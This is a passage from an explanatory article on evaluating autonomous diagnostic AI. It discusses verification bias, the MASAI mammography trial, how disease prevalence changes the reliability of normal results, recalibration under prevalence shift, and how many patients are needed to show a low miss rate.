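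Jia and colleagues give the example of software that reads bowel biopsies, 30% to 40% of which are normal. The software could report normal results on its own when it was confident, while a pathologist would review every abnormal result, regardless of the software's confidence. The low-prevalence effect, in which readers miss more disease when it is rare, gives this proposal some support, because removing normal cases makes disease more common among those left. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, radiologists reading a list in which half the women had cancer found 81% of the cancers without AI, compared with 61% in the original screening, but cleared only 67% of the healthy women, compared with 98%. As with any autonomous clearing, disease would also be missed when the software was confident but wrong, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks tend to be overconfident.

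Emanuel and his co-authors predict that AI will be ready to do some medical tasks alone by 2030. Two of them have a financial interest in this, since Neal Khosla runs the AI company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. They acknowledge that much of their evidence comes from simulated patients. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, takes the opposite view, saying in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop".

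The strongest reasons for keeping a clinician involved mostly concern work other than catching errors in images. Wachter (2026) expects in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* that AI will become good at making sense of messy real cases, but thinks patients will still value what physicians do beyond diagnosis and choosing treatment. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes an argument by the physicians Parsons and Rodman that someone has to weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk and answer for the outcome, even if AI diagnoses better.

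This is a good argument for having a doctor discuss a cancer diagnosis with the patient and decide on treatment, but a weaker one for having a radiologist sign 200 normal reports a day. If the hospital allows only a few seconds for each report, the radiologist becomes responsible for errors without enough time to find them.

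## When does anyone learn that a diagnosis was wrong?

If one of those 200 normal reports is wrong, the radiologist who signed it may not find out for a year or more. A false alarm is discovered much sooner. When a radiologist or the software flags a mammogram, the woman returns for more images and perhaps a biopsy, which usually show within weeks whether she has cancer. A woman with a normal report gets no further test until the next screening round. If the report missed a cancer, the first sign may be a lump she finds herself.

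The next test can also be wrong. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed within two years of a normal screening result. In 16 of these cases, the Swiss screening programme had investigated further at the time and ruled out cancer, so the women's screening results would have counted as false alarms until their cancers appeared.

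### Verification bias

Uneven follow-up distorts measured accuracy. *Verification bias* arises when a patient's test result affects whether they get the reference standard. Suppose again that software flags 90 of the 100 patients who have a disease. Its true sensitivity is 90%, but the figure a hospital calculates depends on which patients it follows up.

| Whom the hospital follows up | Patients known to have the disease | Measured sensitivity |
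| --- | --- | --- |
| Only flagged patients | 90 | 90 of 90, or 100% |
| Flagged patients, plus two cleared patients who return with symptoms | 92 | 90 of 92, or 98% |
| Everyone | 100 | 90 of 100, or 90% |

Doctors checking for prostate cancer, for example, usually offer a biopsy only to men whose blood level of a protein called PSA is above a threshold. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites a trial in which 17% of men below one common threshold had cancer on biopsy. In ordinary practice, most of those men would not have had a biopsy and would have counted as correctly cleared.

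Researchers can try to correct for the missing patients. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of them have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 have cancer. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan's sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%. The correction assumes that the biopsied patients are typical of everyone with the same scan result, which implies about 67 cancers in the abnormal group and 50 in the normal group. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 67 out of 117, or 57%.

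The corrected figure depends on very few people. If 2 of the 40 had cancer instead of 5, the figure would be 77%. It would be 87% with one and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which a tenth got the reference standard. Its corrected accuracy estimate was about as precise as that of a fully verified study of 100 people. A very sensitive test leaves few missed cases to find, so the correction is least reliable for the software that a hospital would most want to let work alone.

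AI studies have the same weakness. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* found that verification bias was the most common bias in the studies of thyroid lumps it reviewed. These studies generally had a confirmed diagnosis only for lumps that surgeons had removed. AI models trained and tested on those patients probably look more accurate than they would be among everyone with a thyroid lump.

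### How long the truth takes

The delay varies enormously between conditions. The times below are typical, and individual cases can fall well outside them.

| Missed condition | What usually reveals it | Typical time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart attack on an ECG | Blood tests, then an X-ray of the heart's arteries | An hour to a day |
| Stroke | MRI, a repeat scan or worsening symptoms | Hours to weeks |
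| Fracture | A radiologist's later reading, or a repeat X-ray if the pain continues | A day to two weeks |
| Cancer at screening | Symptoms or the next screening round | Months to two years or more |

The contrast with driving is weakest for heart attacks. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity and can look normal during an attack. But whatever the ECG shows, doctors also measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. *Predicting Occlusion Myocardial Infarctions in the Emergency Department Using Artificial Intelligence* (Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues, 2026) gives a wait of up to 45 minutes for the first result. *Effectiveness of rapid rule-out strategy for acute coronary syndrome* describes a standard European protocol that repeats the measurement one hour after the first. If software wrongly reads an ECG as normal, the blood test can reveal the error within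 hours, much as a car's next camera image can correct the last one.

Even this can be too late to prevent harm. Nyström and colleagues studied 24,511 patients with chest pain at five Swedish hospitals, 467 of whom had a heart attack caused by a blocked artery. Those who had angiography, the X-ray that shows the blockage, waited a median of almost six and a half hours for it. Guidelines recommend at most 90 minutes, which the hospitals achieved for 5.4% of the 467.

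Following up every patient also makes the software look less accurate. Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, ran a commercial AI model on ECGs from the same 24,511 patients. The model detected 52% of the blocked arteries, while the standard ECG criteria detected 23%. In *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, an AI model trained for the same task flagged 93.8% of heart attacks with an identifiable cause in the arteries. But those were American patients whom doctors had already selected for emergency angiography because of their ECGs. The Swedish patients were unusually hard cases, since ambulances took people with obvious ECG changes straight to specialist care. Even so, the 93.8% figure doesn't measure how well the software detects heart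 attacks that nobody suspected.

Strokes can take longer to confirm, partly because the usual reference standard, a type of MRI that shows recently damaged brain tissue, misses some of them. *Where Does the Signal Go?* cites a study in which the first scan was negative in 19% of strokes affecting the arteries at the back of the brain and 2% of those at the front. In *A retrospective analysis of negative diffusion-weighted image results*, five of the patients whose first scan was negative (15%) had a visible stroke when doctors scanned them again a week later.

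Some patients have gone home by the time anyone learns that their diagnosis was wrong. Aksoy and Ekiz (2026), in *Diagnostic spectrum of unplanned acute hospital admissions within 30 days*, followed older people who came to Turkish emergency departments with vertigo, a false sense of movement. Hospitals admitted 74 of them with a stroke within 30 days. Of these, 37 were admitted at the first visit, 29 returned within a week of going home, and 8 returned later. Aksoy and Ekiz warn that a later admission does not prove a mistake, because the stroke may have happened after the first visit.

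A patient with a missed fracture is more likely to come back, because the fracture usually keeps hurting. A thin crack in a wrist bone may be invisible on the first X-ray but show up about two weeks later, once the bone has started to heal.

A small breast tumour usually causes no pain, so a missed one can go unnoticed. Subelack and colleagues studied interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They found that 12% were diagnosed within six months of screening, 25% in the next six months and 63% in the second year. If a software fault leads to 100 interval cancers among women screened in a single month, and they are diagnosed at that pace, the programme will know of 12 after six months and 37 after a year. The software may have been clearing scans with the same fault throughout that time. If the next screening round catches a missed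 cancer, the statistics count it as a successful detection for that round, not as an interval cancer.

### What the MASAI trial could report, and when

The strongest evidence on AI and interval cancers comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening, and later excluded 19. In the standard group, two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, the software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, for examinations scoring 8 or higher, the software's marks on suspicious areas.

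The results came out in three stages. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported on the first 80,000 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covered cancers detected in the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers.

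| Result | Published | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women (first 80,000) | August 2023 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Women recalled for further tests | August 2023 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False alarms, as a share of all women | August 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | August 2023 | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women (whole trial) | March 2025 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
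| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | January 2026 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | January 2026 | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | January 2026 | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Anyone could have estimated the specificity in 2023. Almost all the women were healthy, so a false-alarm rate of 1.5% implied a specificity of about 98.5%. The sensitivity could not be calculated until 2026, because it depends on the cancers that screening did not find. In the AI group, screening found 338 cancers and another 82 were diagnosed between screenings, so sensitivity was 338 out of 420, or 80.5%.

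Lång and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2023 that using AI was safe. That was a reasonable provisional judgment because random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. If screening found more in one group, it had probably missed fewer there. A hospital that simply switches on new software has no comparison group, so a high detection rate might only mean that more of its patients have cancer.

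Gommers and colleagues tested whether AI support was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a margin they set at 20%. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Since 18% is within the margin, the AI strategy narrowly passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", and there were 82 interval cancers with AI compared with 93 without, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger because it also takes account of the extra cancers found at screening.

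At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the trial's interval cancer rate does not show what would happen if the software cleared low-scoring examinations on its own. The trial tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, and newer versions existed by the time the final results appeared. This delay complicates monitoring after deployment, because the best evidence about a product may come from a version its maker has already replaced.

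### When the reference standard is itself in doubt

Some tumours become visible only after the screening examination, so an interval cancer does not prove that anyone made a mistake. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) asked three radiologists to look again at the screening images from 46 interval cancers, this time knowing where each cancer had appeared.

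| What the radiologists saw at the cancer site | Interval cancers |
| --- | --- |
| An obvious finding, so probably a reading error | 8 (17%) |
| Subtle signs that would not necessarily justify a recall | 10 (22%) |
| Non-specific signs that did not justify a recall | 9 (20%) |
| Nothing that justified a recall | 19 (41%) |

In earlier reviews of ordinary mammograms, the share of reading errors ranged from 4% to 40%, partly because the reviews used different methods. Subelack and colleagues mixed in 90 normal mammograms and did not tell their radiologists where the cancers were. Their panel would have investigated 31% of the interval cancers further. The same software could therefore appear to have missed many cancers or very few, depending on how a hospital runs its review.

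Using an expert panel as the reference standard also limits how well software can score. In Moshina and colleagues' study, Transpara gave a 63-year-old woman's 2019 scan the highest risk score and marked one spot. Two years later, doctors diagnosed an early cancer there. The reviewing radiologists saw nothing on the 2019 scan that justified a recall, even though they knew where to look. If their opinion had been the reference standard, the software's mark would have counted as a false alarm. The mark may have been a lucky guess, since the software's top mark was in the wrong place for 11 of the 27 interval cancers in which it marked anything. But a study that uses radiologists' opinions as the reference standard, as Plesner and colleagues' Danish study did, cannot distinguish a lucky guess from a real finding that the radiologists missed.

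The reference standard for the Swedish heart attacks also depended partly on experts. When the national register did not show clearly whether an artery had been blocked, doctors reviewed the angiography reports and sometimes the films. For patients who never had angiography, they relied mostly on a very high troponin level. Sometimes the cause remains unclear even after follow-up, as it did in 104 of the 662 cases in *Vestibular syndromes, diagnosis and diagnostic errors in patients with dizziness*.

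Cancer screening raises a harder problem, because some cancers would never have caused harm. Finding one is called *overdiagnosis*. The patient gets unnecessary treatment, but the biopsy confirms cancer, so the software's result counts as correct.

MASAI may include some of these cases. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have surfaced at the next screening round or later, and some might never have surfaced. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell which. The doubt is greatest for *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group had 68 of these, compared with 45 in the standard screening group.

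There are good reasons to think that the extra cancers were not all harmless. Hernström and colleagues found that about half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade, the type more likely to become dangerous, and that low-grade ones did not increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also interprets the extra detections as a benefit, since most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Even if all 23 extra in situ cancers were harmless, excluding them from the count would lower the AI group's sensitivity only from 80.5% to 79.3%. But nobody can check whether an individual cancer was harmless, because once doctors have removed a tumour, they can't observe how it would have developed.

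### Why crashes are easier to count

A crash is usually obvious at once to the people in the car, and often has to be reported. In 2021, the American road-safety regulator ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Missed diagnoses often go unnoticed, so researchers have to estimate how many there are. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*, a review by Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues for a federal agency, did this for American hospitals. Springston's *Several Groups ‘Deeply Concerned’ About AHRQ’s ED Diagnostics Report* gives the estimate as 7.4 million misdiagnosed patients in 130 million visits a year, or 5.7%. Emergency medicine organisations called the review's conclusions misleading and incomplete, and no register of errors exists that could settle the dispute.

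Rare driving harms also take a long time to measure. Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on American roads. At that rate, a fleet that drives 5 million miles a year would have one death every 16 years on average, so its operator could not quickly show that it was safer than human drivers. But the operator learns of each death almost immediately and can look for the cause before the next one. A screening programme also needs many cases to measure a rare error, and it may take two years to learn of each one.

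## How does disease prevalence change what a level can promise?

A screening programme that needs two years to count its missed cancers has to rely on an estimate in the meantime. For software that clears examinations on its own, the obvious estimate is the negative predictive value, which is the probability that a normal result is correct. This probability depends on how common the disease is among the people examined, as well as on the software.

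### One program in two populations

Suppose software flags 99% of the people who have a disease and clears 40% of those who don't. A screening programme and a hospital clinic each use it on 100,000 people, with the same threshold.

| | Screening programme | Hospital clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | 0.6% | 30% |
| People with the disease | 600 | 30,000 |
| People with the disease whom the software clears | 6 | 300 |
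| People without the disease whom the software clears | 39,760 | 28,000 |
| Everyone the software clears | 39,766 | 28,300 |
| Wrong results among those cleared | 1 in 6,600 | 1 in 94 |
| Negative predictive value | 99.985% | 98.9% |
| People left for clinicians | 60,234 | 71,700 |
| Share of those people who have the disease | 1.0% | 41% |

If *p* is the prevalence, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the software correctly clears a share *Sp*(1 − *p*) of everyone examined and wrongly clears a share (1 − *Se*)*p*. The negative predictive value is the first share divided by the sum of both:

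NPV = *Sp*(1 − *p*) / (*Sp*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *Se*)*p*)

A normal result is 70 times more likely to be wrong in the clinic than in the screening programme, although the software is the same, because the disease is more common in the clinic. The software clears 1% of people with the disease and 40% of people without it, so a normal result divides the odds of disease by 40. In the screening programme, the odds start at 600 to 99,400, or 1 to 166, and end at about 1 to 6,600. In the clinic, they start at 1 to 2.3 and end at 1 to 93. To match the screening programme's error rate for normal results while still clearing 40% of healthy people, the software could miss only 4 of the clinic's 30,000 patients with the disease, instead of 300.

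Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, found a similar gap with real X-rays. They trained a model at one American hospital, where 1.2% of X-rays showed pneumonia, and also tested it at another, where 34.2% did. At each hospital, they set the threshold so that the model caught 95% of pneumonia cases. The negative predictive value was 99.8% at the first hospital and 88.4% at the second, where about one in nine "normal" results was wrong.

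Some of the difference in prevalence came from the labels. In the second hospital's data, an X-ray counted as pneumonia if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A hospital therefore has to decide what counts as the disease before it can measure prevalence.

### A high score for finding nothing

Software that called all 100,000 people in the screening programme normal would have a negative predictive value of 99.4%, even though it would miss all 600 people with the disease. Tossing a coin for each person would give about the same value. A company that advertises a negative predictive value of "over 99%" for a screening product has therefore not shown that the product detects anything.

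Overall accuracy has the same flaw. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, discuss approved software that detects unsuspected blood clots in the lungs with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. In a hospital where 3% of patients have such a clot, the software is right 95% of the time, but reporting that no one has a clot would be right 97% of the time.

Negative predictive value can also improve without the software finding any more disease. If the software in the example cleared 80% of healthy people in the screening programme instead of 40%, it would still miss the same six people, but the error rate among those cleared would halve, to about 1 in 13,000.

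Sensitivity and the number of misses per 1,000 people examined are harder to inflate in this way.

| | Negative predictive value | Sensitivity | Misses per 1,000 examined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software, 0.6% prevalence | 99.985% | 99% | 0.06 |
| Everyone called normal, 0.6% prevalence | 99.4% | 0% | 6 |
| Software, 30% prevalence | 98.9% | 99% | 3 |
| Everyone called normal, 30% prevalence | 70% | 0% | 300 |

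Software that flags everyone has perfect sensitivity, so a hospital also needs to know what share of examinations the software clears. Sensitivity also doesn't show how many cases the software will miss, because that depends on how many people have the disease. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* (Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats, 2012) compares two tests for latent tuberculosis, with sensitivities of 81% and 88%. Among 10,000 people, the more sensitive test would find 7 more cases if 1% are infected and 210 more if 30% are infected.

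### A condition that no single scan reveals

A car's operational design domain might exclude heavy rain, which the car can detect with a sensor before it starts driving itself and during the trip. The operational design domain of software that clears scans should include disease prevalence, because the error rate among cleared patients depends on it. But prevalence describes a group of people, so the software cannot measure it from one scan. A healthy woman's mammogram may look the same whether she came for routine screening or because she had felt a lump.

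A scan contains some clues about its origin. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the two main hospitals. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. The network could also distinguish X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, which used a different manufacturer's machines.

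A diagnostic model can learn to use these clues instead of signs of disease. Zech and colleagues tested this by mixing X-rays from the two hospitals and varying how common pneumonia was at each. They scored each model on how well it ranked X-rays with pneumonia above those without, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Pneumonia in the training data | Score on new X-rays from the same two hospitals | Score at a third hospital |
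| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at one, 0.1% at the other | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The second model looked much better until it was used at a hospital outside its training data. Recognising the hospital also wouldn't help if its patients changed but its machines stayed the same.

Hospitals can define the domain by something they do know, such as why the patient came. Vara's certificate, for example, covers organised screening but not women with symptoms. This works only if the hospital keeps the groups apart. Suppose the screening programme in the example also sends the software 2,000 scans from women with symptoms, 10% of whom have the disease. The software would clear 722 of these women, 2 of them wrongly, or 1 in 361. The error rate across everyone it cleared would still be about 1 in 5,000, so the programme's overall figures would barely show the problem.

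Even the programme's own prevalence takes years to establish. In Kelly and colleagues' older British data, screening had found cancer in 0.8% of women. That rose to 1.7% after 39 months of follow-up, which added cancers diagnosed between screenings and at the next one. The software's measured sensitivity was 91% counting only the cancers first found at screening, and 54% counting all of them. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible, or even present, at the first screening. A programme that used the 0.8% and 91% figures to estimate how many cancers it misses could still greatly underestimate the number.

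### When sensitivity and specificity change too

The worked example assumes that only prevalence differs between the screening programme and the clinic. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, while acknowledging that they can vary indirectly with prevalence. Treating them as stable is risky for software that moves between settings.

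Moving a test from a hospital to the general population typically lowers its sensitivity and raises its specificity. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why. Many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 millimoles per litre, and measurement error matters most for people close to that cutoff. Where diabetes is rare, a larger share of those who have it are only just above the cutoff, so the test misses more of them. Most people without it are well below the cutoff, so the test wrongly flags fewer. The mix of mild, severe and borderline cases causes this *spectrum effect*, and prevalence is only a rough guide to that mix.

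The way researchers choose their patients can exaggerate a test's accuracy further. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a test for bacterial infection that researchers tried on patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and on healthy controls from an orthopaedic clinic. Its sensitivity and specificity were both 97% in that group, but 72% and 92% in the general population. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with cold symptoms have a bacterial infection, about 1 in 290 negative results would be wrong at the first level of accuracy, and 1 in 31 at the second.

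In the worked example, suppose the disease is at an earlier stage in the screening programme and harder to see, so the software's sensitivity there is 95% instead of 99%, while its specificity rises from 40% to 45%. The software now misses 30 people instead of 6, and 1 in 1,500 normal results is wrong instead of 1 in 6,600. A normal result is still much safer in screening than in the clinic, but the gap has shrunk from seventyfold to sixteenfold.

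How often this happens is less clear. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses that found a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point that prevalence rose.

*Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings* (2022) shows both effects in real patients. Geersing, Takada and colleagues combined data on 35,248 people with suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. One method they tested was an eight-item checklist that doctors use to rule out a clot in lower-risk patients without further tests.

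| | Patients who came to emergency care themselves | Patients whom another doctor referred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average prevalence in this setting | 7% | 20% |
| Sensitivity of the checklist | 95.7% | 97.6% |
| Specificity of the checklist | 22% | 12% |
| Share of patients it ruled out | 21% | 10% |
| Share of those patients who had a clot | 1.1% | 6.0% |

The checklist caught a larger share of the clots in referred patients, but its "no clot" results were wrong five times as often. The higher sensitivity and lower specificity roughly cancel out, so most of the increase in wrong "no clot" results comes from the higher prevalence of clots among referred patients. A hospital that looked only at sensitivity would have chosen the wrong setting for the checklist.

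### Adjusting software to a new prevalence

If only prevalence changes, the correction is simple. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this *label shift*, in which the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) explains that the software's probabilities can be updated directly using the ratio of the new prevalence to the old one.

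Suppose developers train software on data in which half the patients have the disease. Klontzas and colleagues note that studies for regulatory approval commonly use a prevalence of about 50%, because a realistic prevalence would require far more patients. The software gives a scan a 10% probability of disease, or odds of 1 to 9, and such probabilities are accurate in the developers' data. In the clinic, where prevalence is 30%, the odds of disease before the scan are 3 to 7 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying 1/9 by 3/7 gives odds of 1 to 21, or a probability of 1 in 22. In the screening programme, the same calculation gives about 1 in 1,500. A hospital willing to clear scans with a risk below 1 in 1,000 could clear this one in the screening programme but should refer it in the clinic. To stay within the same limit in the clinic, the hospital would need a much lower score threshold. That would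 be safer, but the software would clear fewer people and save less work.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested this kind of correction on 30 medical image tasks. They trained networks, then changed how common each condition was in the test data. Thresholds tuned on the original data no longer worked well. Recalibrating the scores to the new prevalence reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 25%, and required an estimate of that prevalence but no newly labelled scans. Few researchers appear to recalibrate, since only one of 53 papers that used the same datasets explicitly mentioned it.

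These results are encouraging, but the test was easy. Godau and colleagues created the new populations by drawing different proportions from the same images, so by design the disease looked the same in each population and there was no spectrum effect. The most common condition was also only ten times as common as the rarest, whereas in the screening programme healthy people outnumber diseased people by 166 to 1.

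A hospital may not know its prevalence well enough to apply the correction. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), which also uses 30 medical tasks, reports that prevalence can be estimated reliably from data. The simplest way is to work backwards from the share of people the software flags. In the worked example, it flags 60% of healthy people and 99% of diseased people, so at prevalence *p* it flags 0.60 + 0.39*p* of everyone. If it flags 60.23% of people, *p* is about 0.6%.

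For a rare disease, small errors can greatly change this method's estimate. If the specificity at the new hospital were 39% instead of 40%, the software would flag 61.2% of people, and the hospital would conclude that 3.1% had the disease, five times the true figure. More sophisticated methods use the full range of scores, but they also depend on those scores being accurate. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) treats one common correction as something to test, because it may not find the right prevalence when a model's probabilities are inaccurate.

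Hospitals can also set the threshold by the number of alerts. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* proposes measuring sensitivity on a set of X-rays with many cases of disease, then using scores from routine practice to keep the number of alerts manageable. Kelly and colleagues took a similar approach when their software recalled too many women. They did not yet know which women had cancer, so they aimed for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's. After the change, the software recalled 6.7% of women at one screening service and 10.0% at the other, where the first reader recalled 4.7%.

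A change in prevalence could not have caused most of the increase in recalls. The software was recalling 11% to 12% of women, compared with 6.5% in the older data, and cancer was so rare that even doubling its prevalence would have raised the recall rate by less than one percentage point. Kelly and colleagues point to newer mammography machines, changes in how human readers behaved, and a different mix of cases. The recall rate helped show that something had changed, but it can't show how many cancers the software misses.

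### What each arrangement can promise

The same software can advise a clinician who reads every scan, clear some scans itself and leave the rest to a clinician, or make every diagnosis alone. In the worked example, the results would be as follows.

| Arrangement | Screening programme, 0.6% | Hospital clinic, 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice on every scan | "Normal" lowers the risk from 1 in 167 to 1 in 6,600; a flag raises it to 1 in 101 | "Normal" lowers the risk from 30% to 1%; a flag raises it to 41% |
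| Deferral, with the software clearing the rest | 40% fewer scans to read, 6 people missed | 28% fewer scans to read, 300 people missed |
| Full autonomy, with every flag a diagnosis | 6 people missed, 59,640 healthy people told they have the disease | 300 people missed, 42,000 healthy people told they have the disease |

As advice, a normal result is more informative in the clinic, where it makes a serious possibility unlikely, than in screening, where the clinician already expected a normal scan. But a risk of 1% may still be too high to send a patient home without anyone reading the scan. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of software that looks for bleeding in the brain, estimates that fewer than 2% of the scans the software labels negative in typical emergency departments contain a bleed.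 The meta-analysis uses this figure to support reading those scans after the flagged ones, which is reasonable if they are still read soon enough for the patients who do have a bleed. The figure would be a poor reason to leave the scans unread, since up to one in 50 of those patients could go home with a bleed.

Deferral is easiest to justify in screening. A hospital could object that the software misses 1% of the disease in both the screening programme and the clinic, and that radiologists miss more. The average radiologist in Leibig and colleagues' breast screening study missed about 13% of cancers. If the hospital only wants to know whether the software misses less than its radiologists do, sensitivity is the right measure and prevalence makes no difference, apart from the spectrum effect. But prevalence does affect how much radiologist time the software saves for each patient it wrongly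 clears. If a scan takes one minute to read, it saves 110 hours per wrongly cleared patient in the screening programme and 94 minutes in the clinic.

Disease also remains rare in the screening scans left for radiologists after clearing. Its prevalence rises only from 0.6% to 1.0%, so radiologists would probably still miss a larger share of cases than they would if disease were common.

Full autonomy requires the software to be right both when it finds disease and when it doesn't, which is much harder in screening. At a sensitivity of 99%, it would need a specificity of 99.4% in the screening programme for even half of its positive diagnoses to be correct, but only 58% in the clinic. The software for lung clots that Klontzas and colleagues discuss has a specificity of 95%, and 63% of its flags would be false alarms at a prevalence of 3%. Clearing people without a clinician is therefore safer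 in screening than in the clinic, but diagnosing them without one is less safe.

The International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis has proposed letting the acceptable error rate for ruling out a blood clot rise slightly with prevalence, because even a normal CT scan doesn't rule one out completely. Geersing and colleagues cite a study in which 1.2% of patients had a clot within three months of a normal scan, as did 6.3% of those at high risk. The proposed limits allow a method to be wrong about at most 1.86% of the people it rules out in emergency care and 1.95% in hospitals and nursing homes. The society meant these limits for planning studies, not for treating patients, but Geersing and colleagues applied them as an illustration. The eight-item checklist met the limit for patients who came to emergency care on their own but not for those who were referred. None of the methods they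 tested met the limit for people already in a hospital or nursing home.

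## How much evidence shows that an autonomous diagnosis is safe, and stays safe?

A limit on wrong results is useful only if a hospital can tell whether its software stays within that limit. When the software rarely misses anything, checking this requires a very large number of patients. The result may also no longer hold once the scanners, the patients or the software change.

### The rule of three

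Suppose software flags all 300 diseased patients in a test. Its *miss rate*, the share of diseased people it clears, was zero in the test, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate were 1%, the software would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of flagging all 300. Researchers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

The general version is the *rule of three*. If there are no failures in *n* trials, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon with no complications in 50 operations could still have a true complication rate of 6%.

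For missed disease, only patients who have the disease count towards *n*.

| Miss rate to rule out | Diseased patients needed, with no misses | People examined at 0.6% prevalence | People examined at 30% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13%, about the average radiologist's in Leibig and colleagues' study | 23 | 3,800 | 77 |
| 1% | 300 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 500,000 | 10,000 |

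A low miss rate is therefore hardest to prove in screening, even though a normal result is safest there. A study of 500,000 women would be nearly five times the size of the MASAI trial, and the researchers would then have to wait for the follow-up period to end.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they assume the software misses no cases. With one miss among the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and the study would have to include roughly 475 diseased patients, still with only one miss, to bring it back below 1%. Software with a true miss rate of 0.5%, well below 1%, would have only a 22% chance of missing none of 300 diseased patients.

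Researchers can save time by testing the software on 300 stored scans from patients with known cancers. That is a sensible first step, but an archive contains only cancers that somebody eventually found, scanned with the machines in use at the time.

A hospital could also require only that the software do better than a radiologist, as in the first row. This is reasonable if the software replaces the radiologist's reading. But if the software clears some scans and radiologists read the rest, the cancers missed at each step add up. If the software missed 10% of cancers and radiologists missed 13% of the rest, 22% would go undetected.

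Some statisticians object to ignoring what was known before a new test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that an estimate should include all the available information, and that deliberately cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. Software that has done well on 100,000 scans deserves more trust than software with no record, but how much more depends on whether the new hospital resembles the old ones. At the London sites that Kelly and colleagues studied, thresholds set on older scans no longer worked as intended.

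### What driverless cars have shown

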